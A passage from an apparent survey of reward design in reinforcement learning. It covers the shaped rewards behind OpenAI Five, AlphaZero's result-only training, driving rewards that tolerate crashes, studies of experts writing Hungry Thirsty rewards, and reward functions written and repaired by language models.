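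OpenAI attributed the improvement between The International and the match with OG to eight times more training, not to a better reward, and then retired the system.

### Why one guide misled and the other did not

In both games, the rewarded events normally go with progress. In Dota, gold makes heroes stronger, and a team has to break through the enemy's buildings to reach the ancient. A boat that is racing also hits targets as it moves along the course, so a closer link to winning does not fully explain why Dota's reward worked better. The boat's reward failed because the agent could collect targets without making progress, and the same is partly true of Dota. Creeps keep coming, much like the targets in the lagoon, and a hero can earn gold from them for as long as the game lasts.

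Dota's reward also matched winning imperfectly. At one stage the five heroes tended to move together along a single lane and fight whoever they met, which earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. Later, while investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%, while the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues suspect that training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the reward.

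The record suggests that the Dota 2 reward changed little after people who knew the game designed it, rather than being corrected repeatedly until it worked. In *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi (2018) posted the team's July 2018 weights on GitHub and wrote that "our local Dota experts" had designed them at the start and tweaked them only a handful of times. The weights for gold, experience, health, death and kills are the same in the final version, as are the totals for each type of building and the combined 10 for winning and destroying the ancient. The team later added a few entries, such as a penalty for losing the courier.

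The designers did make one correction after watching the agent. To break up the group of five, they assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment showed that this made little difference. The designers also failed to notice a mistake, a large penalty for reaching level 25, in a version that was already beating amateur teams. The experts' initial knowledge of the game probably mattered more than their later revisions, and the reward did not have to be exactly right.

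Self-play seems a better explanation, though only a partial one. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. If it had spent a whole game collecting gold, an attacking opponent would have destroyed its buildings, and the opponent's gains would have been subtracted from its reward. The boat also had rivals, but it lost no reward when they finished first.

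However, an opponent can exploit a bad habit only if it has learned how, and a copy of the agent often has the same weaknesses. The habit of grouping five heroes in one lane developed in self-play. In March 2017 an early agent could beat other programs but responded poorly to human opponents. Later a test player consistently beat the one-against-one agent. In both cases the agent improved after the team varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely in training, which exposed it to situations that its copies would not have created.

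A simpler difference is that OpenAI Five received a reward for winning, while the boat received none for finishing. A Dota agent that gathered gold forever would have given up a reward that grew in relative importance as the game went on, and the result-only experiments show that an agent could learn a good deal from this reward alone. The boat had no comparable reward to counteract misleading rewards for in-game events. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences by experiment. One could start by training the boat with a large reward for finishing, or OpenAI Five without the subtraction.

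### AlphaZero and the final result

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained DeepMind's AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by having it play against itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because it got no reward for taking pieces, it could not learn to pursue that reward at the expense of winning, a problem that Sutton and Barto describe.

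A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. In training, this means following 800 simulated lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has not yet tried often. The program then plays a move in proportion to how often the search chose it. These proportions are called π. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

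(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term brings the estimate closer to the actual result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small.

After nine hours and 44 million training games, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, winning 28 and drawing 72. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

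Learning from the result alone was probably easier in chess than in Dota, partly because a game of chess lasts about 80 moves instead of 20,000. An untrained player that faces itself also wins about as often as it loses, so unlike an agent in a long corridor, it does not have to wait for its first success. The search also gives the network something to learn from at every move, because the move it finds is usually better than the network's first guess. OpenAI Five used no search and got its detailed signals from the shaping reward.

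### How much knowledge was built in

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no domain knowledge except the rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats an agent's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

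AlphaZero and its Go-playing predecessors had a good deal of built-in domain knowledge. DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules, the structure of the board and the tree search. They also used convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. They designed AlphaGo Zero to use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules or tree search and worked from the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that this system would have failed at Go and concludes that the board-game programs owe part of their strength to what their designers built in. That is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it. He also warns that methods that work for two-player games with no hidden information may not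 work for other problems.

Silver and colleagues had already disclosed much of this. Their paper lists the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, including the use of the rules in search, the grid-shaped inputs, and a cap on game length based on how long games usually last. They had dropped the rotations and reflections, and they used nearly the same settings for all three games. They describe the tree search as general-purpose, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, likewise credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

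Part of the objection doesn't apply to MuZero, a later DeepMind program. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), MuZero learns a model of the rules during self-play and searches only within that model. Its designers still supplied the search algorithm, but they no longer had to supply the rules for it.

Whether the tree search undermines the claim of a blank slate depends on what one thinks designers should leave out. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that they should build in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers become more powerful, so on this view tree search is the right kind of thing to build in. Marcus could reply that choosing tree search for board games but not for Atari already takes knowledge of the task.

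Marcus seems right that "blank slate" is an overstatement, but the knowledge built into AlphaZero differs from that in a shaping reward. The rules determine which moves are possible, and the search is a way of comparing them. Neither includes a judgment that one position is better than another, except when the game is over. Stockfish's developers gave their program values for each piece and for features such as king safety, and OpenAI's Dota experts assigned a reward value to every tower. AlphaZero had to learn such judgments itself, and it learned many of the same ones as people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game.

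## Specialists writing rewards: driving software and a controlled study

OpenAI's Dota 2 experts could check their reward against winning, but driving has no such undisputed measure of success. A good drive is safe, legal, quick and comfortable, and the designer has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had turned these judgments into numbers.

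### Eight checks on nineteen papers

In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers. Thirteen were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the review began. The other six came from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for closer study, wrote to the researchers behind them for missing details, and applied eight checks. They treat a failure on any of the last three checks as a warning rather than a definite fault.

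| Problem | How many papers had it |
|---|---|
| Shaping rewards with no guarantee of safety | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| A crash returns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward tolerates too much risk | 9 of 9 |
| The agent learned to exploit a loophole | 1 mild case |
| The reward omits something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
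| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| The paper describes the task incompletely | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits that usually, but not always, go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The one mild loophole came from a racing game, where the car missed the fastest line because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

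It was sometimes hard to tell whether a reward was a guide or part of the task. One paper rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane was clear. Some US states require this by law, so whether the reward is part of the task depends on the state.

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how a reward can cover sensible concerns and still go wrong. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. If it drives half of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the other lane and wrecks itself, its return is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car gets 0. The designers included a penalty for crashes, but it cancels only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

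A perfect driver would still avoid the crash, because completing the route earns a return of about 1,003. The size of the penalty matters when a crash is possible but not certain, as it is on any real journey.

### How much crashing a reward allows

Knox and colleagues measured this with a test from utility theory. Suppose a completed trip returns S, a trip that ends in a crash returns C, and staying parked returns I. If the car crashes with probability p, driving and parking are equally good when

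(1 − p)S + pC = I, which gives p = (S − I)/(S − C).

If the car crashes less often than this break-even probability, the reward favours driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with S = 10, C = −50 and I = 0, which gives a break-even probability of 10/60, or one crash in six trips. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, so the reward favours driving it, though most people would leave it parked. To lower the break-even probability to one in a million, the designer would have to set C to about −10 million.

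Only two of the nine driving rewards ranked a completed trip above parking and parking above a crash, so only they have a break-even point. One was for crossing a road junction and the other for driving through a crowd. To express the results as distances, Knox and colleagues counted each crashed trip as half a trip. At the junction's break-even point, the car completes about five 20-metre trips for every crash, or 0.11 km per collision.

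| | S | C | I | Break-even p | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction reward | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| Crowd reward | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16–17 | | | | | about 2,000 |
| US driver aged 16–17 | | | | | about 75,000 |

(The article prints −515.71 as the crowd reward's C, but its own penalty formula gives −2,342, which also reproduces its break-even point.)

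The human figures come from two ratios in the article. Under the crowd reward, the stricter of the two rewards, deploying a car would be worthwhile even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk driver's crash rate at 37 times the usual rate for that age. These rates include only collisions reported to the police, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but unreported minor collisions are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

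Under the other seven rewards, a car that was certain to crash halfway through the trip still earned a higher return than one that stayed parked, so no crash rate would make parking the better choice. One of the seven was for the racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. The calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall results.

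A practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a large penalty may teach it never to move. Some of the robot arms in the Hindsight Experience Replay experiments similarly learned not to touch the box. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. With the second method, the smaller penalty guides early learning but no longer affects which policy is best once the penalty reaches its true value.

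Even a careful designer would find some of these numbers hard to choose. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same, on average, as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels.

### A reward that suits one agent

The driving researchers adjusted their rewards until the agent behaved well. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why they found no disastrous loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm noticed with their bicycle. But this method also fits the reward to one agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the agent changes. The practice is common well beyond driving. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed,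 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

Their test used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls between some of the cells. In each episode the agent has 200 steps to move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. The task metric, which defines success, counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry.

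A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues built 5,196 such rewards, leaving out ones that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and ranked the rewards by the agents' total score on the task metric during training. They then repeated the process with different discount factors and learning rates.

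These rankings were almost unrelated, which suggests that a reward that is good for one agent may not be good for another. The researchers compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, so about 54% of pairs of rewards kept the same order, ignoring ties. It was 0.04 and 0.12 for the other comparisons of discount factors, and 0.11 for a comparison of two learning rates.

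One reward gave 0.1 in the state with neither hunger nor thirst and −1 in every other state. In 1,000 further runs at each setting, agents trained on it averaged, out of 400,000 steps, about 12,600 without hunger at γ = 0.99 and about 94,300 at γ = 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents on 107 rewards that people had written for the task, using Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Only the rankings for PPO and A2C agreed noticeably, with a tau of 0.25. For both, the best reward was the unshaped task metric. Another reward scored about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C in 30 further runs.

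Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative under the conditions the designer tuned it under but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Such a reward can make comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the algorithm the designer used while tuning has an advantage.

The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ten runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings, which lowers the correlations. Changing γ can also change which policy is best, as it did in the corridor with a flat bonus for forward steps, so some rewards may have favoured different behaviour at different values of γ. But the learning rate does not affect which policy is best, and the rankings at different learning rates barely agreed either.

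### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same world. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning or had passed a class that covered it in depth. They came from four US research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

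To check each final reward, the researchers calculated the best policy under it and measured that policy's score on the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward that led to the wrong behaviour in at least one version of a very small task.

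All but one of the participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. On average, they tried about four rewards. Twenty-two participants tried several and settled on one that worked at least in the easiest layout. The researchers concluded that 15 of these had overfitted their final choice, meaning that a reward they had discarded did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

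This measure sets a low bar for overfitting. A participant who tried several rewards had several chances to discard one that happened to suit one of the three algorithms, and a difference of only four steps per episode counted as clear. When the researchers instead compared average scores across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted. The finding that 16 of 30 rewards favoured the wrong behaviour does not depend on how overfitting is measured.

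### Judging states when the agent adds up rewards

The participants spoke their thoughts aloud, which revealed that 83% of them made the mistake of judging how good each state was and giving better states higher numbers. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The table compares the resulting reward with the task metric.

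| State | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, its best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The reward does rank single moments reasonably, since an agent that has had a drink is closer to being able to eat than a thirsty one.

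A rough calculation for food and water nine steps apart shows why. The walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent can then earn 10 by eating for about ten steps before thirst returns. Walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9. The whole trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7, assuming the agent does not become thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns up to 8.4, and still about 5 if the agent is thirsty on one step in eleven.

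Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Despite knowing about this problem, the participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone found the same habit in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. If people naturally judge one moment at a time, it may be better to change how the software uses their numbers. With γ = 0, as in Dorigo and Colombetti's robots, a judgment of each action is exactly what the agent needs.

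The numbers could also serve as a potential. The agent would then gain reward when it quenched its thirst and lose that reward when it became thirsty again, so it could not accumulate reward by staying at the water. The task metric would still have to supply the reward for eating. Participants in the study did not have this option, so it is unknown whether it would have helped them.

### Fifty-one designers and three ways to pass on knowledge

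*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* describes a larger study in which 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers tried to speed up Q-learning. They could group states so that the agent treated them as one, specify which states and actions were similar so that experience with one also updated the others, or write a shaping reward. The researchers concluded that shaping was the most natural method for most designers, which may explain why people are drawn to it. Sixteen of the students worked on a simple football game in which the researchers supplied the shaping, so the conclusion is based on the other 32 students and the three programmers.

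Half of those 32 students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey on an open grid of 20 by 20 cells. Agents trained with their shaping rewards beat the unshaped agent in 15 of 16 cases. On average, the shaped agents needed about 45 steps to catch the prey during training, compared with 144 for the unshaped one. Nearly everyone rewarded moves towards the prey. Because the grid has no walls, the direct route is always open, unlike in the lava maze. Students also rated shaping less mentally demanding than defining similarities, averaging 44 out of 100 compared with 71.

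The other 16 students worked on Super Mario Bros., where 11 of the 16 shaped agents did worse than the unshaped one. The obvious hint, to move right towards the princess, sends Mario into enemies and gaps. The other two methods also failed for most students. They had 45 minutes for each method, and each test took up to half a minute, so the task may have needed more time. But these students rated shaping the least suitable of the three methods for this game, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 8.3 for similarities. Shaping seems natural mainly when the designer can see a simple measure of progress.

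The three programmers had as much time as they wanted, and all their shaped agents beat the unshaped ones. More revision did not necessarily help. The Pursuit programmer tried about a dozen shaping rewards and found the first worked best. The Mario programmer's best was his first or second, and he felt his later attempts got worse the more time he spent on them. OpenAI's Dota 2 experts also relied largely on their first set of numbers.

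The Pursuit programmer's reward was unusually small, adding or subtracting only 10⁻²² per move, compared with 1 for catching the prey. This was probably enough to break ties while all the agent's value estimates were still zero, but far too little to outweigh a catch.

### Do the remedies work?

A common suggestion is to write down the task metric first and keep it separate from any guidance. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's return under both the true reward and the shaped one. Booth and colleagues say designers should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

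Their own experiment suggests that this is useful but insufficient. The participants knew the task metric from the start, and their software plotted it during every training run, yet 16 submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in some layout. The layout changed at random between training runs, so a participant might never have tested a reward on the hardest layout. The separate metric did let the researchers identify the bad rewards.

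In driving, the designer first has to create the metric. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which avoids having to invent weights for unlike things. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10 and the only risk is a crash that kills one person, the trip breaks even at a crash probability of about one in 1.2 million, a far stricter threshold than in any of the nine rewards. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had used a reward expressed in money.

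Another remedy is to ask people which of two whole trajectories they prefer, and check that the preferred one has the higher return. A trajectory is a complete record of what happened in an episode. Muslimani and colleagues turned this check into a score in 2025. If C pairs agree with the person's preferences, D pairs disagree and there are no ties, the score is

(C − D)/(C + D),

so it runs from −1 to 1. The full version, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a form of Kendall's tau that also adjusts for ties. A designer can calculate it without training an agent. Potential-based shaping does not affect it, provided that the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states and the task has no time limit.

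In the driving example, a person would rank a safe trip first, then parking, then a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash last. A reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash puts the gamble above parking. Five of the six pairs agree with the person's ranking and one disagrees, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The wrong pair is the one that matters for safety, though the score may look fairly good. If the designer leaves out the gamble and compares only the safe trip, parking and the crash, the same reward gets a perfect score. The method therefore depends on someone thinking to include the dangerous comparison.

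Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the score, and they found the work easier with it. However, the researchers had used the task metric to produce the preferences behind the score, so it gave participants good information about the right answer. A real expert's preferences might be less consistent.

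The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), was a harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All eleven participants could see how their weights scored the landings in the pairs, but only six also saw the overall score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small its true size is very uncertain.

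Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that learns the reward from the preferences. The original score counts each pair as right or wrong, so a tiny change in the reward usually leaves it unchanged and gives a learning algorithm no signal for improving the reward. They replaced this count with a smooth function of the difference in return. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as those from the standard preference-learning method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they captured different driving styles better.

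*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) combines both remedies in a procedure for non-experts. The designer first breaks the task into its basic objectives and finds measurable outcomes for each. An algorithm then uses a cause-and-effect diagram to select a smaller set of outcomes as the terms of the reward. Finally, a person answers questions about which trajectories are better, and each answer narrows the range of possible weights. This procedure addresses the missing concerns and arbitrary weights that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. But the weights can penalize crashes only as heavily as the person's answers imply, so someone still has to decide the smallest chance of a crash that would justify leaving the car parked.

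## Reward functions written by language models

Participants in Booth and colleagues' study each tried about four reward functions in an hour. A large language model can write hundreds, and its training data probably includes many of those published by experts. Several research groups have therefore tested whether such a model can do this work in place of an expert.

### Eureka: write, train, select, revise

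The best-known early system came from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write rewards for simulated robots. A user gives Eureka a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the part of the simulator's code that computes the agent's observations, and a task metric that scores trained agents. Eureka then works in rounds:

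1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as short Python programs.
2. Eureka uses PPO to train an agent on each program that runs.
3. It selects the candidate whose agent scores best on the task metric.
4. It shows GPT-4 that candidate and a log of its training, and asks for 16 revisions.

Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so a task could use up to 400 candidates.

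The log records the task metric and the value of every term in the reward at intervals during training. The metric alone shows that a reward failed, but not why. If a term barely changes, for instance, the agent is not learning to influence it, and the prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop it. When the researchers replaced the log with the metric alone, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

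The revisions do not always make sense to a human reader. For a robot hand that has to turn an object, GPT-4 added an "angular velocity penalty" above a speed of 0.5, but the formula makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster, from nearly 0.2 per step just above the threshold to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Ma and colleagues present this as one of the improvements. The search selects rewards only by how well the trained agent scores, so a term can survive even if it does the opposite of what its name suggests.

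Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it matches their count of 24 tasks on which Eureka equalled or beat the human reward. Eureka had an advantage because it chose its best reward with the same metric used for the comparison, but the PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Nobody tested how well an expert would do with 400 training runs and the same logs.

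### A bonus that pays for waiting

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward function without search. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on nine MiniGrid mazes and four simulated robot tasks. The reward programs could read the agent's position and what it was carrying, and record earlier events in the episode.

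They found two common kinds of failure. In the first, called reward flooding, small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for success. One program for DoorKey-8×8, in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward step. The agent moved in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had, and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second, the model's program misinterprets the environment's code, for example by treating the number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. A third kind, in which the bonuses are too small to help, was rarer and harder to identify.

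Another program for the same maze shows how flooding works. It gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step on which the agent had the key and the door was still shut.

Suppose the agent is standing at the door with the key. With MiniGrid's standard limit of 640 steps for this maze, each step of delay lowers the reward for reaching the goal by 0.9/640, or about 0.0014. But the agent receives 0.01 for each step it waits before opening the door, so each step of delay raises the total reward by about 0.0086. After 400 steps of waiting, the agent has gained an extra 3.4, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1.

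Discounting reduces the problem but does not remove it. At the study's γ of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If the agent opens the door at about step 40 and reaches the goal ten steps later, it gets 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰ × 0.93, or about 1.09, so opening the door is still slightly better than waiting. But an agent that has never reached the goal has learned only that opening the door earns 0.25 and ends a stream of 0.01 rewards worth up to 1, so the bonus discourages it from exploring the room where the goal is.

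### Repairing the rewards

Wang and colleagues built a loop to find and fix such mistakes. It trains an agent on the new reward function for 500 episodes and accepts the function if the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. Otherwise, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking, and values below 0.1 for both trigger a warning that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku then receives its code, the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and revises the reward function up to three times. Finally, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

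In the DoorKey example, the first revision removed the bonus for holding the key. Success in the short training runs rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. The table shows average success rates over ten runs for six of the mazes.

| Maze | Task reward only | First attempt | After repair | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
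| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The repaired rewards helped greatly in two mazes, but in LavaGap and FourRooms the agents did better without shaping. In the other three mazes, no method exceeded 8%.

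Much of the improvement came from the list of common mistakes, which the researchers had written. When they gave Haiku only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The difference between these figures and the full method's was too uncertain to show that the warnings helped.

In a stricter test, the researchers included the advice and a full description of the code in the first prompt. They also tried two stronger models.

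| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first attempt | DoorKey-8×8, repaired | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |

The misunderstandings of the code disappeared. None of the six differences between first attempts and repaired rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, a simpler method did at least as well. It consisted of writing two rewards, keeping the better one and revising it twice using only the results. A good first prompt therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of the repair loop.

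The warnings were sometimes wrong. In a small test on KeyCorridor, with three runs per version, turning off the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%. A useful reward can trigger this warning early in training, when the agent is collecting bonuses for real progress but has not yet learned to finish the task.

The problem was worse in two running and hopping tasks, which have no definition of success. The system recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking every time. In response, Haiku removed terms that had been helping. On the hopping task, agents trained on the repaired rewards reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with one based on whether the return was rising. This stopped the false warnings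 but did not clearly improve performance.

### Letting the model supply only a potential

None of these rewards had to be potential-based, so the policy-invariance theorem does not guarantee that errors in them leave the optimal policy unchanged. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used the model only to supply a potential. They used small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to guide simulated robot arms.

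During training, the system repeatedly picks two camera images and asks the model which is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." A separate network learns a score r for each image from these answers, under the assumption that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The system squeezes the score into the range 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. When the network changes, the system recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

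The researchers compared this method with the task reward alone, a human-written dense reward, and an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward. They tested seven tasks, with five runs each. The potential-based agents learned faster than those with only the task reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on two. They did better than agents trained with the human-written reward at pressing a button. Adding the score directly worked about as well as the potential-based method for opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn a stove knob and flip a light switch.

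The models' answers were often wrong. They were right 75% of the time for the microwave and 59% for the button, but only about 48% for opening a drawer or a door, which is no better than chance. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of its comparisons, whatever the images showed.

Müller and Kudenko measured the effect of such errors by replacing the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent eventually learned to open the door. It learned more slowly at first than an agent with only the task reward, but later did better. They suggest that even bad guidance may have made exploration more efficient. The small gains on the door and drawer tasks are therefore weak evidence that the model contributed useful knowledge.

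### What the potential protects against

The theorem keeps the model's mistakes from changing the best policy, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) notes that a bad potential can delay learning by any amount. It can also lead an untrained agent into danger, as the straight-line potential did in the lava maze. If the task reward is wrong, adding the potential does not correct it.

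The guarantee also depends on getting the formula right. In Hounwanou and colleagues' design, a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores how close the agent is to the current one. For subgoal g, they define the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

and claim that no error in the scores can change the best policy. But the terms do not cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up the key and gets a score of 1 for "pick up the key". The next subgoal is "open the door", for which the same state scores 0.2. The agent receives credit for the 1 but gives back only 0.2 on its next step, so it keeps about 0.8. It has earned an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal, which can change the best policy. To fix this, the designer has to use the new subgoal g′ for the arrival score:

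F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

The researchers' numerical check could not reveal the problem, because it used a three-state task whose potentials depended only on the state.

A potential also cannot correct a language model's errors outside the shaping reward. In a small trial, Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off because the model was too slow to score every step. The three agents still received the model's subgoals, but phrases like "Turn left to face east again" never matched the phrases the program used to detect progress, so all three stayed on their first subgoal throughout training.

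Another way to make a model's advice correctable is to put it directly into the agent's value estimates, as Wu (2024) did in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*. Wiewiora had recommended much the same for potentials.

### Where the knowledge comes from

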